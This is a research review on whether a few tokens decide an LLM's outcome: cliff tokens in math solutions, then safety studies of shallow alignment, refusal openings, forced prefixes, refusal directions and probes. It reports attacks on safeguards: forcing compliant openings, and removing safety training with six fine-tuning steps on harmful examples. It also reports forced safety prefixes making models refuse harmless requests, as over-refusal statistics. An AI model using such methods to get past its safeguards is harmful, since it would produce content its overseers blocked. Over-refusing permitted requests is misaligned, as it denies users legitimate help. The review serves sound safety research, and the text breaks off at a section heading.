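The best evidence for this view comes from wrong answers to math problems, because every rollout can be checked against an answer key, which leaves no dispute about what counts as a failure. In its strongest form, the claim is that many failed solutions were going well until the chance of success fell sharply at one or a few tokens, and that sampling a different token there would often have led to a correct answer.

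This plausibly happens because the model cannot delete what it has written, so any wrong number carries into later calculations. Bigelow and colleagues draw a comparison with speech, in which a person who says "hole" instead of "hotel" is unlikely to change the story to match, but a language model might.

### Early evidence from GPT-3.5

Bigelow and colleagues ran Forking Paths Analysis on GPT-3.5 in 2024. With 30 questions per task, the share of texts with a change point and the mean survival rate (the chance of sampling a whole text without branching off to clearly different answers) were:

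| Task | Texts with a change point | Mean survival rate |
|---|---|---|
| CoinFlip (simple yes-or-no puzzles) | 0% | 0.20 |
| StoryCloze (stories with two permitted endings) | 7% | 0.27 |
| GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) | 27% | 0.18 |
| AQuA (multiple-choice mathematics) | 30% | 0.33 |
| HotpotQA (questions that chain several facts) | 32% | 0.26 |
| MMLU (multiple-choice knowledge) | 43% | 0.13 |
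| LastLetter (joining the last letters of four names) | 63% | 0.30 |

In the best-known example, from HotpotQA, the model had to identify an American actress born on June 19, 1972. For the first 33 tokens, the most likely final answer was the correct one, Robin Tunney. At token 34 the model wrote "Mia", the start of "Mia Sara", and the distribution of final answers concentrated almost entirely on that name. Had the model written "Robin" at that position, the answers would have been completely different. Mia Sara was also born on June 19, but in 1967. The model later made a second false claim, that she had appeared in the film in question, but the answer was already settled by then.

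Some forks occur at tokens that look irrelevant. In one GSM8K solution, the most likely answer became $3,528 if the model opened a parenthesis after "weekly consumption" and $504 if it wrote "by". Both were wrong, and the correct answer, 21, had been the most likely at the start.

Other change points are less interesting because they only mark where the model writes down its answer. In a physics question from MMLU, the model wrote out a formula that gives 8.9, then stated the result as 9.8. At the first digit of the result, 9 had a probability of 54% and 8 had 29%. If several answers are still likely when the model states one, there will always be a change point at that token. Many of the change points in AQuA, MMLU and LastLetter were close to the end of the text, and some may be of this kind.

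The survival rates in the study that proposed forking tokens also give the view only partial support, because they show signs of many small risks adding up. CoinFlip had no change points, yet sampling had only a 20% chance of avoiding every branch to a different distribution of answers. In most texts the risk built up slowly over many tokens, though in some of them survival also dropped sharply at a few tokens.

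### Cliffs in 1,610 solutions

Ko and colleagues have since run a much larger test on seven models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. Each model wrote one solution to each of the same 230 problems: 100 from GSM1K (grade-school level), 100 from MATH500 (harder, up to competition level) and all 30 from AIME 2025. The researchers kept every solution, right or wrong. They found 709 cliffs, in 358 of the 1,610 solutions.

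The other 78% of traces had no cliff. In some, the model succeeded comfortably. In others, it failed without ever having much chance of success. For Llama-3.2-1B, the smallest Llama model, 52.5% of the wrong solutions never reached a success probability of 0.18, the minimum for a cliff. In its 30 failed AIME solutions, the probability stayed below 0.05 throughout. A few pivotal tokens don't explain those failures, which fit the view that the prompt settles the outcome.

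In six of the seven models, wrong traces had more cliffs on average than right ones. This sounds like evidence that cliffs cause failure, but some difference of this kind follows from the arithmetic of the curve. Let p be the success probability before a token and V the expected squared change at that token. Among traces that end up wrong, tokens that lower the chance of success are over-represented, and the average value after the token is

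p − V/(1 − p).

Let p be the chance that a trace ends right, and V the variance of that chance after the next token. Among traces that do end right, the chance after the next token averages p + V/p. Suppose p is 0.5 and the next token moves it to 0.2 or 0.8 with equal probability. Then 80% of the traces that end wrong dropped to 0.2, compared with 20% of those that end right. Counting cliffs (sharp drops in p) in wrong and right traces therefore cannot show how much any one of them mattered.

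### Deleting the cliff and trying again

The more informative test uses new rollouts. For each wrong trace with a cliff, Ko and colleagues sampled 64 continuations from just before the first cliff token and 64 from just after it. New samples are essential because a token may have passed the original test when its rollouts happened to go badly, and reusing those rollouts would reproduce the same chance result.

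The results on GSM1K, as the chance that a single continuation reaches the right answer, were:

| Model | Traces | Cliff deleted | Cliff kept | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 21 | 0.60 | 0.23 | 0.37 (0.23 to 0.50) |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 31 | 0.52 | 0.20 | 0.32 (0.23 to 0.42) |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 20 | 0.59 | 0.32 | 0.27 (0.15 to 0.41) |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 20 | 0.63 | 0.38 | 0.25 (0.17 to 0.34) |
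| Gemma-3-4B | 8 | 0.67 | 0.49 | 0.18 (0.02 to 0.37) |
| Qwen3-8B | 4 | 0.43 | 0.28 | 0.15 (−0.01 to 0.31) |
| Qwen3-4B | 4 | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.02 (−0.08 to 0.13) |

The effect is large and clearly real for the Llama models and the smallest Qwen model. The two larger Qwen models have only four traces each, and their intervals include zero. The differences on MATH500 were somewhat smaller, from 0.09 to 0.32, and AIME had only 11 wrong traces with a cliff across all the models.

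Across all 242 wrong traces with a cliff, deleting the first cliff token raised the chance of success by about 0.23 on average. This understates how much better the alternatives were, because the model can draw the same token again after the deletion. By the formula behind the 1 − q bound, if the model gave the cliff token a probability of 0.4, a difference of 0.37 means that the chance of success was 0.62 higher with the alternatives than with the cliff token.

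The same test on the 116 traces that contained a cliff but ended correctly gave an average difference of only about 0.11. The cliff tokens in these traces had all shown drops of at least 0.18 in the original rollouts, so many of the drops must have been smaller than they first appeared. The section on noise covers this problem.

Ko and colleagues also report that when they deleted the cliff, at least one of the 64 new continuations succeeded in every wrong trace. This adds little, because a token counts as a cliff only if the estimated success probability before it was at least 0.18. With a true probability of 0.18, the chance that all 64 attempts fail is about three in a million. The result with the cliff kept is more informative. On average, 86% of those traces still had at least one success in 64 attempts, so most could still succeed after the cliff.

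### Falls and recoveries

Of the 358 traces with at least one cliff, 47.2% had two or more. In some traces, the second cliff may continue the same fall, for example from 0.9 to 0.6 and then to 0.3. In others, the model partly recovers between cliffs, as Qwen3-4B did in its AIME solution.

About a third (32.4%) of the traces with a cliff still ended correctly, and within the Qwen and Llama families larger models recovered more often. The share rose from 27.6% for Qwen3-0.6B to 51.5% for Qwen3-8B, and from 23.2% for Llama-3.2-1B to 35.1% for Llama-3.1-8B. Larger models may be better at noticing their mistakes, or they may have had a higher chance of success left after the cliff, and these figures don't separate the two explanations.

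The earlier study by Lin and colleagues looked for the token at which the chance of success reaches zero and stays there. They found one in all 100 of the wrong MATH solutions they examined and in 99 of 100 from GSM8K. But a finished wrong solution has a success probability of zero, so nearly every failure must contain a first point after which success is impossible. That point would exist even if the chance of success had fallen gradually over hundreds of small steps.

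Making the model avoid that token gives better evidence. When Lin and colleagues banned it and let the model choose another, about 30% of single continuations reached the right answer, and over 90% of problems had at least one success in 64 attempts. In their leading example, the banned token was "owed", which never led to the right answer, while "paid" often did.

The drop at that token can be much smaller than this 30%, however. If the model gave the banned token a probability of 0.9, the success rate just before it was only 0.1 × 0.30, or 0.03, so almost all chance of success had already been lost. Ko and colleagues' results were close to this, with most of the loss usually coming before these tokens. When they resampled from just before the tokens without banning them, 5% to 15% of continuations succeeded on GSM1K, depending on the model, compared with 13% to 43% from just before the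 first cliff. (They counted traces without the relevant token as zero.)

Lin and colleagues also compared the positions of their critical tokens with those of the errors that human annotators marked. The positions differed in 65% of the GSM8K solutions and 87% of the MATH solutions. In GSM8K, the critical token came before the marked error 33 times and after it 32 times. In MATH, it came before the error 56 times and after it 31 times. When the critical token came after the error, the model could still have corrected itself for a while. When it came first, the solution was already lost by the time the first visible mistake appeared.

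The tokens also belong to several types. In GSM8K, 32 of the 100 were numbers, 22 content words such as "owed", 18 function words, 15 punctuation marks and 13 mathematical operators. In MATH, operators were the largest group, with 31. It is hard to say which types are especially risky without knowing how common each is in the solutions, but a search that checked only numbers would miss most of these tokens.

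### Three types of cliff

Ko and colleagues sort cliffs by how the model came to write the token. A deterministic cliff is the most likely token at a position where the model was almost certain. An uncertain cliff is also the most likely token, but other tokens had a real chance. A sampled-off cliff is a token that was not the most likely one but was selected by random sampling. The entropy cut-off of 0.056 from the previous section separates certain from uncertain positions.

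| Model | Deterministic | Uncertain | Sampled-off | Sampled-off among all tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 47.9% | 34.4% | 17.7% | 3.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 44.4% | 36.1% | 19.4% | 2.5% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 29.8% | 41.9% | 28.2% | 3.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 22.0% | 25.2% | 52.8% | 4.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 16.8% | 25.3% | 54.7% | 4.0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 9.0% | 28.8% | 62.2% | 3.6% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 45.2% | 29.8% | 21.4% | 2.7% |

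(Two rows fall short of 100% because Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-3-4B each had three cliffs of a rare fourth type, in which the draw picked a token with a probability of 1% or less at a near-certain position.)

Sampled-off cliffs, where random sampling picked a token other than the model's first choice, fit the view best. Such tokens are 6 to 17 times as common among cliffs as among all tokens. Ko and colleagues replaced each of Qwen3-8B's 17 sampled-off cliffs with the model's first choice. The chance of success rose in 15 cases, stayed the same in one and fell slightly in one.

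Uncertain cliffs are also real candidates, but greedy decoding would not avoid them, because the harmful token is the most probable one. At these positions, that token is worse than the average of the tokens the model might have written.

Deterministic cliffs are the weak part of the case, because the 1 − q bound rules out a true cliff at a near-certain token. Ko and colleagues interpret these cliffs as a bias shared within a model family, because Qwen3-0.6B made the same choice as Qwen3-8B at 44 of the larger model's 46 deterministic cliffs. But two related models would also agree at most ordinary near-certain positions, such as the second half of a long word. About 500 cliffs remain after removing all 207 deterministic ones.

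In both the Qwen and Llama families, larger models have proportionally more deterministic cliffs and fewer sampled-off ones. Ko and colleagues interpret this as a shift from random to systematic errors. It could equally mean that larger models have fewer true cliffs, so false ones make up more of the total.

### Insights and tangents

A few tokens can also turn a failing answer into a correct one. In *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning*, Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured rises as well as falls in the chance of a correct answer. (CoT, or chain of thought, is the reasoning a model writes before its answer.) They took correct solutions to AIME 2024 problems that the model did not always solve, divided each solution into 20 chunks, and ran 128 rollouts from each chunk boundary.

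Bachmann and colleagues call a rise of at least 0.40 over one chunk an insight, and a fall of at least 0.30 over one or more chunks a tangent. Depending on the model, 36% to 62% of the correct solutions contained an insight and 5% to 41% contained a tangent. Only 15% to 45% of the curves counted as monotone, meaning that they never fell by more than 0.10 from one chunk to the next. The researchers conclude that most of the difficulty lies in a few key steps.

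The curves cover only correct solutions, so each one must climb to 1, and a curve that starts at 0.1 must gain 0.9. Spread evenly over 20 chunks, that would be 0.045 per chunk, so a gain of 0.40 in one chunk is highly concentrated. On the easier MATH-500 problems, where a curve usually has less far to climb, only 19% to 30% of solutions had an insight. Even on AIME, four of the six models produced an insight in fewer than half of their correct solutions.

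In one of their examples, Qwen2.5-7B solved a geometry problem about a box. Its chance of success fell when it tried a standard inequality that is valid but doesn't help here. The chance rose when the model inferred that two sides had to be equal, and again when it found the root of a cubic equation. The last rise came from simple arithmetic that the model tends to get wrong, although it had reliably done harder arithmetic just before.

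In another solution, the curve stayed flat through some of the main ideas and then jumped at the word "corresponding". Without that word, the model usually continued with unnecessary calculations and got the wrong values. The word is close to being a single pivotal token, though a reader would be unlikely to pick it out.

Most of the evidence is coarser than that, because each chunk is a twentieth of the text. In a 10,000-token solution, which is normal for a reasoning model, a chunk is 500 tokens long. A rise of 0.40 over a chunk could come from one token or from all 500 together.

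Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues sort failures by how the likelihood of the correct answer changed during the reasoning. In an "escape", the correct answer was the most likely one at the start but lost its lead. In a "failed rescue", it became the most likely partway through and then fell behind. In a "never discovered" failure, it was never the most likely, and in a "stochastic miss", it was still the most likely when the reasoning ended but the model gave a different answer. Escapes and failed rescues are the natural cases to search for a wrong step that caused the failure. Models with similar accuracy had quite different mixtures of the four types, so accuracy alone does not show how often a model favors the correct answer and then moves away from it.

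They also found that the most accurate combinations of model and task had movement concentrated in fewer steps than average, while those with the shortest reasoning had it spread more evenly. Part of this comes from the concentration index, which cannot fall below 1 divided by the number of steps. They sampled every 16 tokens, and the shortest reasoning averaged 56 tokens, or about four steps, so the minimum score for a typical trace was 0.25. For the most accurate group, with 240 tokens and 15 steps, the minimum was 0.07.

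### Are uncertain tokens the ones that matter?

The 1 − q bound implies that a large true drop requires some uncertainty, and Ko and colleagues found that cliff tokens tend to have higher entropy than other tokens.

But very few uncertain tokens are cliffs. In a 300-token solution, roughly 90 tokens would fall outside the near-certain group. There were about 0.3 cliffs per trace, excluding deterministic ones, so only about one in 300 uncertain tokens would be a cliff.

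Ruan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning via Selective Critical Token Fine-Tuning*, compared entropy with a replacement test as ways to find critical tokens. For the replacement test, they took correct solutions, swapped each token in turn for the model's second and third choices, and let the model finish by greedy decoding. A token counted as critical if both swaps led to a wrong answer. In many cases, fewer than 12% of tokens did. They then trained models on those tokens alone, and separately on the same number of high-entropy tokens. Training on the tokens from the replacement test gave better results for all five models. Qwen2.5-7B, for example, averaged 59.2% on eleven mathematics benchmarks with the replacement test and 55.4% with entropy.

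The two methods select different tokens, but the replacement test does not select pivotal ones either. In "3 × 4 = 12", the "12" is almost certain, so it hardly moves the curve, yet replacing it would often ruin the solution. This helps explain why Ruan and colleagues mark up to about one token in eight, while Ko and colleagues find less than one cliff per trace.

### From wrong answers to unsafe ones

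Ko and colleagues limit their conclusions to mathematics and leave open whether the results hold for larger models, longer reasoning or other subjects. Bigelow and colleagues suggest that a single token could cause a model to produce harmful language, but they did not test harmful requests.

Token-by-token curves for unsafe answers are hard to find. The closest method is in *Refusal Is Not Robustness* (2026), which treats writing as a chain of states, each containing the prompt and the tokens so far. It defines the total probability of all continuations, up to a given length, that an evaluator would label harmful. At the prompt, this probability is p₀, the starting point of the length-limited outcome curve. Recalculating it after every token would give the whole curve. The argument for measuring it is that a model can refuse in the response an evaluator sees while nearby harmful continuations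 still have a meaningful probability.

*Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) resampled actual responses to harmful requests, but treated the reasoning as a single unit. It scored each response for harmfulness from 0 to 1 and compared how much the scores varied when only the prompt was fixed with how much they varied when the reasoning was fixed too. Fixing the reasoning lowered the average standard deviation from 0.212 to 0.108 for a version of Llama-8B that DeepSeek trained to reason, and from 0.045 to 0.003 for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. Much of what varies between runs is therefore decided by the time the reasoning ends. But the reasoning may run to hundreds of tokens, and fixing them all at once cannot show whether one of them was responsible.

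Unsafe answers probably behave differently from wrong sums. A model usually gets a sum wrong because it lacks ability, and its training makes the right answer more likely without guaranteeing it. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, which can make the chance of an unsafe answer so low that an ordinary curve of it would barely move. For some requests, *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* found harmful responses only after 10,000 samples or more. A model that answers a million such requests a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of harm, would still produce about one harmful response daily. We cannot tell from the mathematics results whether the chance of harm in those rare responses rises at one token or over many.

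Errors also spread differently. A wrong factor in an equation carries through to the answer unless the model corrects it. A harmful response has no single number that everything else depends on, and the model can still refuse after several sentences. The closest task to free-form writing in the GPT-3.5 study was StoryCloze, where the model wrote short stories, and only two of the 30 had a change point.

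## The case that the opening tokens decide refusal or compliance

The first word of a response to a harmful request often shows whether the model is refusing. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) reports the first words that Llama-3.1-8B wrote in reply to questions about dangerous biology, chemistry and hacking, with ten responses per question. The large majority of refusals began with "I", but almost none of the other responses did. Those most often began with "The" (31.2%) or "To" (28.2%).

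One view is that the first few tokens commit the model to refusing or complying, and the rest of the response follows from them. The counts for "I" fit this view but don't establish it, because they pool responses to many questions. If a model always refused half the questions and always answered the rest, "I" would separate the two groups perfectly even though chance played no part in whether the model refused.

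### Where safety training changes a model

The view goes back to *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024). The paper compared chat versions of Llama 2 and Gemma with the base models, which have had no safety training. The chat models refused in very uniform language. On 330 harmful instructions, the Llama model began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time, and the Gemma model with "I am unable" 96.7% of the time.

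To find where training had changed the models, the researchers took harmful answers to the same instructions, written by a version of GPT-3.5 with its safeguards removed. They fed these answers to the chat model and the base model and measured how much the two models' probabilities for each next token differed. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which Bogdan and colleagues used to compare outcomes.

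The chat model's predictions diverged from those of a model with no safety training much more over the first few tokens of a harmful answer than later. After a few words, the two models' predictions were close. Qi and colleagues call this shallow safety alignment, and it helps explain why a model is less likely to refuse when it is forced to begin its answer compliantly.

Forcing a response to open with a refusal makes harmful output much less common, even from a base model. Without a forced opening, the Llama base model gave harmful responses to 68.6% of the instructions and the Gemma base model to 85.4%. When the researchers made every response begin with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rates fell to 2.1% and 1.0%. The base models could already continue a refusal, so safety training could prevent many harmful responses just by making models likely to start with a refusal.

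Safety training puts little pressure on tokens after the opening. The probability of a harmful answer is the probability of its first token times the probability of the rest given that token. If the first token's probability falls to zero, so does the whole answer's, even if the rest would be certain to follow that token. People who write example responses rarely begin with harmful instructions and then switch to a refusal, so the model sees few examples of refusing partway through an answer. In reinforcement learning, the model is rewarded for responses it samples, and once it nearly always opens with a refusal, there are few harmful openings left to penalize. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) derives a similar result mathematically. Base models already continue a long enough text consistently, so training mostly changes the early tokens.

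Qi and colleagues also found that removing the safety training changed the first few tokens most. Six training steps on 100 harmful examples raised the Llama chat model's rate of harmful responses from 1.5% to 87.9%.

These measurements compare a chat model with its base model, but an outcome curve follows a single model. A chat model that always refuses a request can differ greatly from its base model at the first token and still have a completely flat outcome curve. The experiments with fixed openings show that an unsafe output is much more likely after a compliant opening than after a refusing one. Like other replacement experiments, they don't show how often a chat model produces a compliant opening on its own.

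### How deep the effect goes

Safety training can also make the later tokens of an unsafe response much less likely. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) took three models with their safeguards removed and trained them on pairs of safe and unsafe responses. They then measured how much the training lowered the log probability of each token in 200 unsafe responses. With the standard method, direct preference optimization, the average reduction at positions 20 to 100 was 3.3, so a typical token became about 27 times less likely. When the training moved from easy pairs to hard ones, the average reduction was 9.0, or a factor of about 8,100.

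Even the standard method therefore had a considerable effect well past the opening. But making the tokens of one harmful answer less likely does not necessarily make the model refuse, since it could write a different harmful answer.

The changes from training can also peak after the opening tokens. *ShallowDefend* (2026) trains a model to assess a request before writing a token that commits it to a decision. The divergence between the trained and untrained versions spreads over the assessment, peaks near the decision token and then fades. Where a model commits to refusing therefore depends at least partly on its training.

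### Different words, same refusal

A model can depart from its usual refusal opening and still refuse in other words. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, 87 of the 91 refusals that Qwen2.5-7B gave to harmful requests under greedy decoding began "I'm sorry, but I". At a temperature of 2, 43% of samples soon left that opening, but about 93% of all samples were still coherent refusals. Even if every sample that wasn't a coherent refusal had left the usual opening, those samples would make up only about 15% of the departures.

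The opening can still matter if the test is whether it begins to refuse, whatever its exact wording. The same study examined refusals from greedy decoding that did not match its list of standard refusal phrases. Only 4.3% began as if complying and declined later. Most opened with a deflection, an objection or an unlisted form of refusal. So these models rarely seem to start helping and then change course, although that is partly because they rarely start helping with requests they would refuse.

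### Small cues in base models

Base models are sensitive to small differences in the opening of a response. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) tested Olmo-3-7B on XSTest, a set of 200 unsafe requests and 250 safe ones that resemble them. They fixed the opening, sampled eight responses to each request and had another model label them.

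| Fixed opening | Unsafe requests refused | Safe requests refused | Harmful responses to unsafe requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.3% | 5.5% | 27.3% |
| A space, then "Okay," | 38.3% | 9.2% | 42.4% |
| A full stop and a blank line, then "Okay," | 81.9% | 4.3% | 0.2% |

The last two openings contain the same word and comma, followed by a blank line in one and a space in the other. After the blank line, the model tended to think about the request before answering, and in one example it called an unsafe request serious and illegal. After the space, it was more likely to answer immediately. When the response opened with "I'm sorry", the model refused nearly all the unsafe requests, but also many harmless ones, such as how to stop a Python process.

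Wang and colleagues attribute these effects to associations in the training data. In one late stage of Olmo's training, 83% of the synthetic examples of step-by-step reasoning began with "Okay". After they replaced "okay" with "chicken" in that data and retrained the model, forcing it to begin with "Chicken" raised its accuracy on a mathematics test from 2.4% to 37.2%. The word's meaning evidently mattered less than the kind of text that followed it in training.

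Position also mattered, at least in mathematics. Inserting "Okay" at the start of the first or second paragraph gave 69% to 71% accuracy, compared with 38% without it. Inserting it at the third to sixth paragraphs gave only 23% to 30%. Reinforcement learning on mathematics also changed the model most at the first two tokens, so the shallow pattern is not limited to safety training.

The safety result may be specific to Olmo. In two Qwen3 base models, the version of "Okay" after a blank line made refusal of unsafe requests less likely. The researchers also added "Okay" to the test by hand, because neither form was among the model's 20 most likely openings. On a separate set of unsafe prompts, the three most likely openings were "I", "Sure" and "I'm". When a base model has those options, its first word may well decide whether it refuses or complies. However, the ranking averages over prompts,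 so the choice of first word may depend mostly on the prompt.

### When the first words written are not the first in the text

An ordinary language model writes its opening words first, so their influence could come from their position in the text or from being written before the rest. Researchers can separate these explanations with diffusion language models, which start with a row of blanks and fill them in over many steps, in any order.

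In *Beyond Token Positions*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) studied two such models, LLaDA and Dream. In both, "sorry" and "can't" most often became the leading candidates within the first 8% of steps and the first 2% to 8% of positions. The researchers then placed a short refusal at different points in a 128-token response before the model filled in the rest. A refusal at the start reduced the LLaDA base model's rate of unsafe responses from 86% to 8%, while one three quarters of the way through reduced it to 42%. For the Dream base model, the rate fell from 66% to 11% with the refusal at the start and to 60% with it three quarters of the way through. A compliant phrase made the safety-trained versions less safe, again most strongly at the start.

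Both where a phrase appears and when the model fixes it therefore seem to matter. A phrase fixed in advance can influence every other word, including those before it in the text, so it should have some effect even at a late position.

A less artificial experiment fixed the next token as "sorry" or "can't" only where the model already ranked that token as most likely. Doing this in the earliest steps made the base models produce unsafe responses less often, but doing it after about step 8 made little difference.

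The models' own choices show a similar pattern. In 98% of the unsafe responses from LLaDA's safety-trained version, a refusal word was the leading candidate for at least one of the first 16 positions at some step. The model fixed a refusal word in place in only 4.1% of these responses, compared with 98% of the safe ones. That difference is largely expected, since a refusal almost has to contain such a word. The duration of the refusal signal is more informative. It lasted an average of 21 consecutive steps before safe responses and only 7 before unsafe ones, so the model may have come close to refusing in the unsafe cases.

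### The first word of a reasoning model

The most direct case for a single decisive token comes from models that reason before answering. *First Token Matters* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared three of DeepSeek's reasoning models with ordinary chat models from the same families. R1-8B is related to Llama-3.1-8B, and R1-7B and R1-14B to Qwen2.5 models.

They began by looking for directions in the network's internal state that correspond to refusal. In each chat model, they switched off the attention heads (components that pass information between tokens) that contributed most to refusing, and recorded how the state changed at each layer. The opposite of that change gave a refusal direction v for the layer. The refusal projection at a token is then

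S = (1/L) Σ hₗ · vₗ,

where hₗ is the state at layer l and L is the number of layers. A higher value means a stronger refusal signal.

Pushing R1-8B's state along the directions lowered its rate of harmful answers on JailbreakBench, a set of harmful requests, from 45% to 21%. Pushing it the opposite way raised the rate to 75%. R1-7B responded similarly.

While the models read a harmful prompt, the reasoning models' projections stayed fairly close to those of the chat models. At the first generated token, the chat models kept a strong refusal signal but the reasoning models' signal dropped. Yang and colleagues measured how much the gap widened at that token, as a percentage of the projections' average size. Over 100 harmful prompts, the figure was 189% for R1-8B, 100% for R1-14B and 20% for R1-7B.

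The drop is not a reliable sign of danger, however. R1-7B had by far the smallest drop, yet it gave harmful answers more often than R1-8B. R1-8B also dropped noticeably on harmless prompts, which may reflect the start of its reasoning. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) used a different readout of the internal state and found that the main drop in poorly protected reasoning models was a sharp fall in the refusal signal over the last few tokens of the reasoning, just before the answer. Neither readout directly measures the chance of an unsafe answer, so a drop in either one need not mean that this chance rose there.

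Forcing the first tokens tests the outcome more directly. Yang and colleagues did this on the StrongREJECT requests, with another model judging the answers.

| Change at the start of the reasoning | Harmful answers, R1-8B | Harmful answers, R1-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.38% | 49.20% |
| "Safety" (one token) | 4.47% | 20.13% |
| "Safety first." (three tokens) | 3.51% | 25.88% |
| "Please think safety first." (five tokens) | 7.35% | 15.65% |
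| "Let's think about safety first." (eight tokens) | 10.54% | 24.60% |
| Refusal direction added to the internal state | 7.35% | 15.02% |

One word removed most of R1-8B's harmful answers and more than half of R1-7B's. Longer phrases were not consistently better, and for R1-8B the eight-token phrase left more than twice as many harmful answers as the single word.

Part of the improvement may come from the models refusing more requests of any kind. With the eight-token phrase, R1-8B's refusals of harmless XSTest requests rose from 5.2% to 22.4%, and R1-7B's rose from 13.2% to 38.0%. Qwen3-8B's refusals, from a model that was much safer to begin with, rose less, from 1.6% to 6.0%. These figures are only for the full phrase, so the single word may have a different effect.

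### When every response begins with "Okay"

Yang and colleagues also sampled many unforced responses to harmful requests from R1-8B and R1-7B. The vast majority began with a word such as "Okay" or "Alright", even when the model later refused. In one readout of the network's final layer, "Okay" had a probability of 0.55 and "Alright" 0.45, while "I", the usual start of a chat model's refusal, rounded to zero.

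A word that opens both safe and unsafe responses cannot explain the difference between them. Suppose R1-8B gives an unsafe answer to some prompt 37% of the time after "Okay" or "Alright" and 4% of the time after words like "Safety", which together have a 1% chance of opening the response. The two rates differ by 0.33, so the choice between the two kinds of opening accounts for 0.99 × 0.01 × 0.33², or about 0.001, of a total variance of about 0.23. That is less than 0.5% of the variance, even though forcing the model to open with "Safety" would prevent most of the unsafe answers.

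The forced openings therefore show that the model is sensitive to its first word, but they don't show that chance decided the outcome there. "Okay" and "Alright" are closer in probability, so the draw between them could still matter if one led to refusal more often. Separate rollouts after each word would show whether it does. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) gives some reason to doubt that the choice of word matters, because the text of the first reasoning token predicted refusal much less well than the model's internal state at that point.

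The choice of "Okay" also seems to depend more on the form of a request than on its content. Yang and colleagues estimated how much each word in the prompt contributed to the model's preference for "Okay" over "Sorry". When the model later refused, the strongest contribution from words such as "Write" was about 3.3 times that of the most influential harmful word. When it complied, the ratio was about 3.5. Because the ratios are so close, this preference also does little to distinguish safe responses from unsafe ones.

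### The rest of the first sentence

The split between refusal and compliance may come a few words later. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* resampled R1-8B's reasoning one sentence at a time, with ten rollouts from each point. On many prompts, the variation in outcomes almost disappeared after the first sentence. The researchers then took opening sentences the model had written, sampled 15 continuations from each, and scored the answers from 0 for a refusal to 1 for full compliance.

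For a request about identity theft, all five openings in their main example began with "Okay, so". In two, the model described someone else asking about the crime, and the average scores were 0.00 and 0.07. In two others, it described itself as trying to work out how someone could commit the crime, and the scores were 0.98 and 0.87. In the fifth, it was trying to work out how to educate someone about the crime, but the score was only 0.18. All five openings came from the model's own reasoning, so they are better evidence of a natural fork than results from forcing in a word like "Safety".

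The sentence-by-sentence test also used 32 prompts selected because different reasoning led to very different outcomes, while the outcome hardly varied once the reasoning was complete. The first sentence could therefore be decisive on these prompts but not on most others. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, which had explicit safety training, settled on an outcome more gradually when tested on prompts selected in the same way. Since a sentence contains many tokens, the result also doesn't identify a single pivotal token.

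### A fixed opening can still set the odds

Defenders of the opening view can reasonably reply that "Okay" may explain why so many runs are unsafe, even though a word that never varies cannot explain why one run was safe and another was not. Similarly, a high speed limit can cause more crashes even though it applies equally to drivers who crash and drivers who don't. If "Okay" starts R1-8B on a kind of reasoning that often leads to compliance, opening with it could account for much of the 37% rate.

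The forced openings support this only in part. All of them mentioned safety, so they both removed "Okay" and added a reminder. A neutral opening such as "The" would help separate the two effects. If it made harmful answers much rarer, "Okay" itself would be a likely cause, but if they stayed near 37%, the reminder would be the better explanation.

Even if "Okay" is a cause of the outcome, it acts much like part of the prompt. The model is almost certain to write it, so its effect on the odds is already in place before the model samples its first token, and writing it barely moves the outcome curve. Any chance difference between a safe run and an unsafe one then has to come from later tokens.

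## The case that the prompt has already settled the outcome

Whether a response is safe may depend mainly on the prompt. On this view, the model refuses some requests nearly every time and answers others nearly every time, so token sampling has little effect on the outcome.

In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) give the fullest argument that the prompt has already settled the outcome. They tested four open-weight reasoning models (Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B) on 2,500 harmful requests and 2,885 harmless ones that look suspicious. Most of the harmful requests were jailbreaks, prompts written to get around safety training, because the safer models refuse nearly all the requests in some standard tests. A final response counted as a refusal if at least three of four safety classifiers judged it to be one. Qwen3-8B complied with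 87% of the harmful requests and refused 6% of the harmless ones, while GPT-OSS-20B complied with 27% and refused 45%.

### Reading the outcome at the first token

Ri and colleagues first tested whether a model's internal state predicts the outcome before any visible reasoning. They enlarged the harmless set to 6,750 prompts, generated one response per prompt, and recorded the state of the model's last layer at the first token of its thinking. They then trained a probe, a simple classifier, to predict from this state whether the model's final response would refuse the request, and tested it on prompts not used in training.

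The probe's AUROC was 0.84 to 0.95, depending on the model, and 0.90 to 0.97 with harmful and harmless prompts pooled. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on refusals and on compliant responses, was 76% to 88%.

A similar probe that used only the first word did little better than guessing, with a pooled AUROC of 0.50 to 0.52 for three of the models and 0.60 for GPT-OSS-20B. A reasoning model's first word hardly varies, as Yang and colleagues found, so it carries almost no information. The internal state at the same position still differs between prompts because it also reflects the request. When Ri and colleagues trained probes at 20 points along the prompt, the signal was weak for most of the request and rose sharply near its end.

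Refusals and compliant responses were easy to tell apart at the first token, harder in the middle of the thinking, and easier again at the end. Five other models, the largest with 32 billion parameters, showed the same dip. The average uncertainty about the outcome can only fall as a model writes, so the dip must come from how much a single token's state reveals, not from the models becoming undecided again. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, found that probes on one token at a time predicted a model's final answer poorly, while a probe that combined the states of all the tokens so far predicted it well.

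### What the thinking changes

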